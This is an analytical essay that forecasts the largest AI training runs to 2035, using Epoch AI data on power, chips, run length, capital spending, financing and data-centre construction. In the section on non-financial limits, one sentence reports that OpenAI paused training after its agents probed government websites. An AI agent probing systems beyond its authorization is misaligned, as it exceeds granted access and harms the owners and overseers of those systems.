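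Considering all the limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint and chips the second. The existing trend would also lead to a run of about that size by 2030, so the study found no reason for growth to slow before then if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, though it left open whether they would.

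### What has changed since 2024

Newer data have changed most of the inputs. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year). Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 43% a year.

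| Input | 2024 study | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest run | 4-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Growth in run length | 1.2-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
| Computing per watt | 1.28-fold a year, plus a one-time doubling | About 1.43-fold a year |
| Computing power of new chips | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| Largest company's power for AI | About 10 GW in 2030 | Over 10 GW in 2027 (OpenAI's own forecast) |
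| One developer's share of world AI compute | 10–40% | 10–15% (OpenAI, end of 2025) |

The 2024 range for new chips combines growth of 30 to 100% in the number of chips with a 44% yearly gain in speed. Actual sales growth has been in the upper part of that range.

The supply of power has also grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it will have as much power in 2027 as Epoch AI assumed the largest company would have in 2030.

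But the trend is also steeper. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029, more than a year sooner than the study expected.

Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), published a few months later, concludes that moving data between chips starts to limit training runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the size the first study found feasible. Much larger batches might get around this, if they train the model as well as small ones do.

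### Fivefold growth against 2.5-fold growth

On Epoch AI's growth rates, fivefold a year for the largest runs and 2.5-fold for newly sold chips, the largest run's share of new capacity doubles every year. If a run starts with a share s, and runs grow a-fold a year while capacity grows b-fold, the run would take up all new capacity after

t = ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

years. With a starting share of 5%, chosen only for illustration, the answer is ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years.

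The actual share seems to be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, roughly triple the number a year earlier, so the average for 2025 was perhaps 10 million. At 40% of peak speed, 10 million could perform about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 used 0.4% of that. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in eight years.

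Long before then, the laboratories would be limited by their share of the world's AI compute, because a developer can train only on chips it owns or rents. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, which had to cover research and customers as well as training. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other programs.

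The leading laboratories can therefore increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the total. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third a year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

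After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year while performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI has greatly sped up economic growth by then.

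### Why runs will stop getting longer

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that run length will reach its economic limit around May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit exists because a developer who starts early has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the date, so what it achieves is proportional to

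L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If hardware improves by 49% a year instead, it falls to 8 months. The rate for algorithms matters more and is much less certain, and at sixfold a year the limit would be under six months.

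Developers gain little by approaching the limit. By this formula, lengthening a run from 6 to 8.6 months uses 43% more compute but improves the result by about 6%. Extending it further to 12 months would cancel that improvement. Run length could therefore stop growing before 2027, and a developer with a good reason could exceed the limit without worsening the result much.

If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, the compute used in the largest run would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by spending more to add chips faster, including in the middle of a run.

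### Cash flow and borrowing in 2026

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that these companies' capital spending had grown by 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

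It did so on schedule, or slightly early. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) for four of the companies. Amazon's was −$33.5 billion, Alphabet's −$9.1 billion, Meta's −$2.1 billion and Microsoft's +$18.6 billion, for a total of about −$26 billion.

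Epoch AI's trends had put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the second half of that year, so both came sooner than expected. But a single quarter can be misleading. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a European fine and a large inventory purchase lowered Alphabet's figure. Over twelve months, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts Amazon's twelve-month figure at −$42.4 billion.

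The same four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. That would be growth of about 37%, down from 84% in the year to the third quarter. Bank of America has a higher forecast of $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its own spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua.

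Spending will grow by about 37 to 60% in 2027, depending on which of these figures are right. If performance per dollar rises by 49%, new computing capacity would grow 2.0- to 2.4-fold, a little less than the recent 2.5-fold. But recent spending forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

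Companies can also borrow or sell shares. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder.

Lenders have also financed younger companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised to build computing capacity for Anthropic. The company announced the plan behind this borrowing when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays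 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, and the evidence supports this for the next year or two. But the guarantees show that lenders would not take the whole risk on Anthropic. Google has made similar promises for the data centres in the same plan, so it bears part of the risk while already spending more cash than it earns.

Shareholders have begun to distinguish between borrowers. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, partly because its search business had slowed. Oracle's shares rose almost 11% when it announced that it would limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI*.

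### Sites, power and memory

For the next two years, forecasts can rely partly on known construction projects instead of the trend alone. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of those that will open by the end of 2028 are already under construction or about to be. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, permits and company announcements. The table compares the record-holding data centres with a line that starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, like Epoch AI's fit, and doubles every seven months.

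| Date | Largest known site | Capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (planned) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids (planned) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion (planned) | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Starting in 2027, the plans fall below the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.7 million in 14 months means doubling about every 11 months instead of every seven. Companies could still enlarge these sites or speed up others, but large projects are more often late than early.

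Training at a single site would also fall behind fivefold annual growth. If Meta used all of Hyperion for 8.6 months at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a run of about 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2028. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would require about 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP by then, or between two and three such sites working together.

A data centre's electricity takes longer to arrange than its buildings. In 2024 Epoch AI found that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the American grid, that transmission lines took about ten years and that transformers could take two. But a company can build a gas or solar plant beside its data centre in under two years. The cost is bearable, as Epoch AI expected power to add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. But gas plants need pipelines, and local opposition can delay any of these projects.

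The supply of memory and packaging is harder to expand by spending more, because few companies provide them. Three suppliers produce almost all the world's DRAM, which is used to make high-bandwidth memory. The investment bank Jefferies expects them to have unprecedented power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). In 2024, TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. If packaging capacity grows 60% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. To sustain 2.5-fold growth, packaging capacity has to grow about 74% a year.

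Shortages have already affected spending. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve.

### What the two sides assume about revenue

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. The current rate is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a quarter to a third of that is 1.5- to 1.7-fold annual growth. Better chips would provide almost that much on a fixed budget, so the forecast implies that budgets will almost stop growing.

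Matching the progress of the about six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Nesov adds that natural text will run out at around the same time, and that current methods of training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities the models already have. If so, more compute would improve models less just as it became harder to afford.

Budgets will level off only if AI revenue grows too slowly to justify much larger ones. Some limit of this kind must exist, because investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP during the AI boom, and three more doublings would take it above 11%.

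People who expect growth to continue point to how fast revenue is rising. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, though capital spending has been growing much faster, at 70% a year.

Depreciation gives a rough estimate of the revenue that continued growth would need. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which might last 20 on average. Assets bought for $1 trillion in these proportions would lose about $126 billion of value a year. For new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow by 68% a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $1.7 trillion in 2028 and $2.8 trillion in 2029.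 By 2030 the assets bought in those three years would be losing about $690 billion of value a year.

AI would have to earn at least that much, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. That amount is nearly ten times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the figures above, but only a little over 1% of the $60 trillion that employers worldwide pay workers each year. Continued growth is therefore plausible if AI systems can soon do a few percent of paid work and their owners can charge for it. If competition lowers prices so much that customers get most of the benefit, revenue could fall short even though the systems are useful.

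Compute can also stop growing for reasons that are unrelated to money or supply and that hardware trends don't reflect. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

### Three projections

The projections below start from Grok 4 and assume fivefold growth until mid-2027, when run length is expected to reach its limit. That gives a run of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. After that, each uses a different growth rate:

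- In the fast projection, runs stop getting longer but everything else continues, so the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year.
- In the middle projection, the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the computing power of new chips does now.
- In the slow projection, budgets stay fixed and the largest run grows 1.49-fold a year, through better chips alone.

The power figures are based on runs of 8.6 months at 40% of peak speed. They start from 1.7 kilowatts per H100 in 2024 and depend on computing per watt continuing to improve by 43% a year, which is less certain after 2030 because of the limits of transistor technology.

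| Projection | Run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Power | Run in mid-2035 (FLOP) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.8 × 10^29 | 13 GW | 3.5 × 10^32 | 1,300 GW |
| Middle | 2.0 × 10^29 | 4.3 GW | 1.9 × 10^31 | 70 GW |
| Slow | 4.1 × 10^28 | 0.9 GW | 3.0 × 10^29 | 1.1 GW |

The middle projection reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the figure from Epoch AI's 2024 study, in mid-2030. The fast one gets there about a year earlier and the slow one about four years later. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, the equipment for the 2030 run would cost about $640 billion in the fast projection, $215 billion in the middle one and $45 billion in the slow one.

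The fast projection cannot last until 2035. The training run it projects for that year would need more than the roughly 1,200 GW that all US power stations can now generate, and it would exceed the limit set by communication delays. At the same price per gigawatt, the middle projection would need a $3.5 trillion machine, so it too would probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI had made the economy much larger.

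Plans for 2027 are close to the middle projection or slightly below it. Announced sites imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year in the largest data centre, and spending forecasts imply 2.0- to 2.4-fold growth in new capacity. A developer could still exceed these rates for a few years by joining several sites or by moving chips from serving customers to training.

The starting point is also uncertain. If a laboratory secretly completed a training run in 2025 that was three times the size of Grok 4's, every compute and power figure in the table would triple. In the middle projection, each level of compute would then arrive about 14 months earlier.
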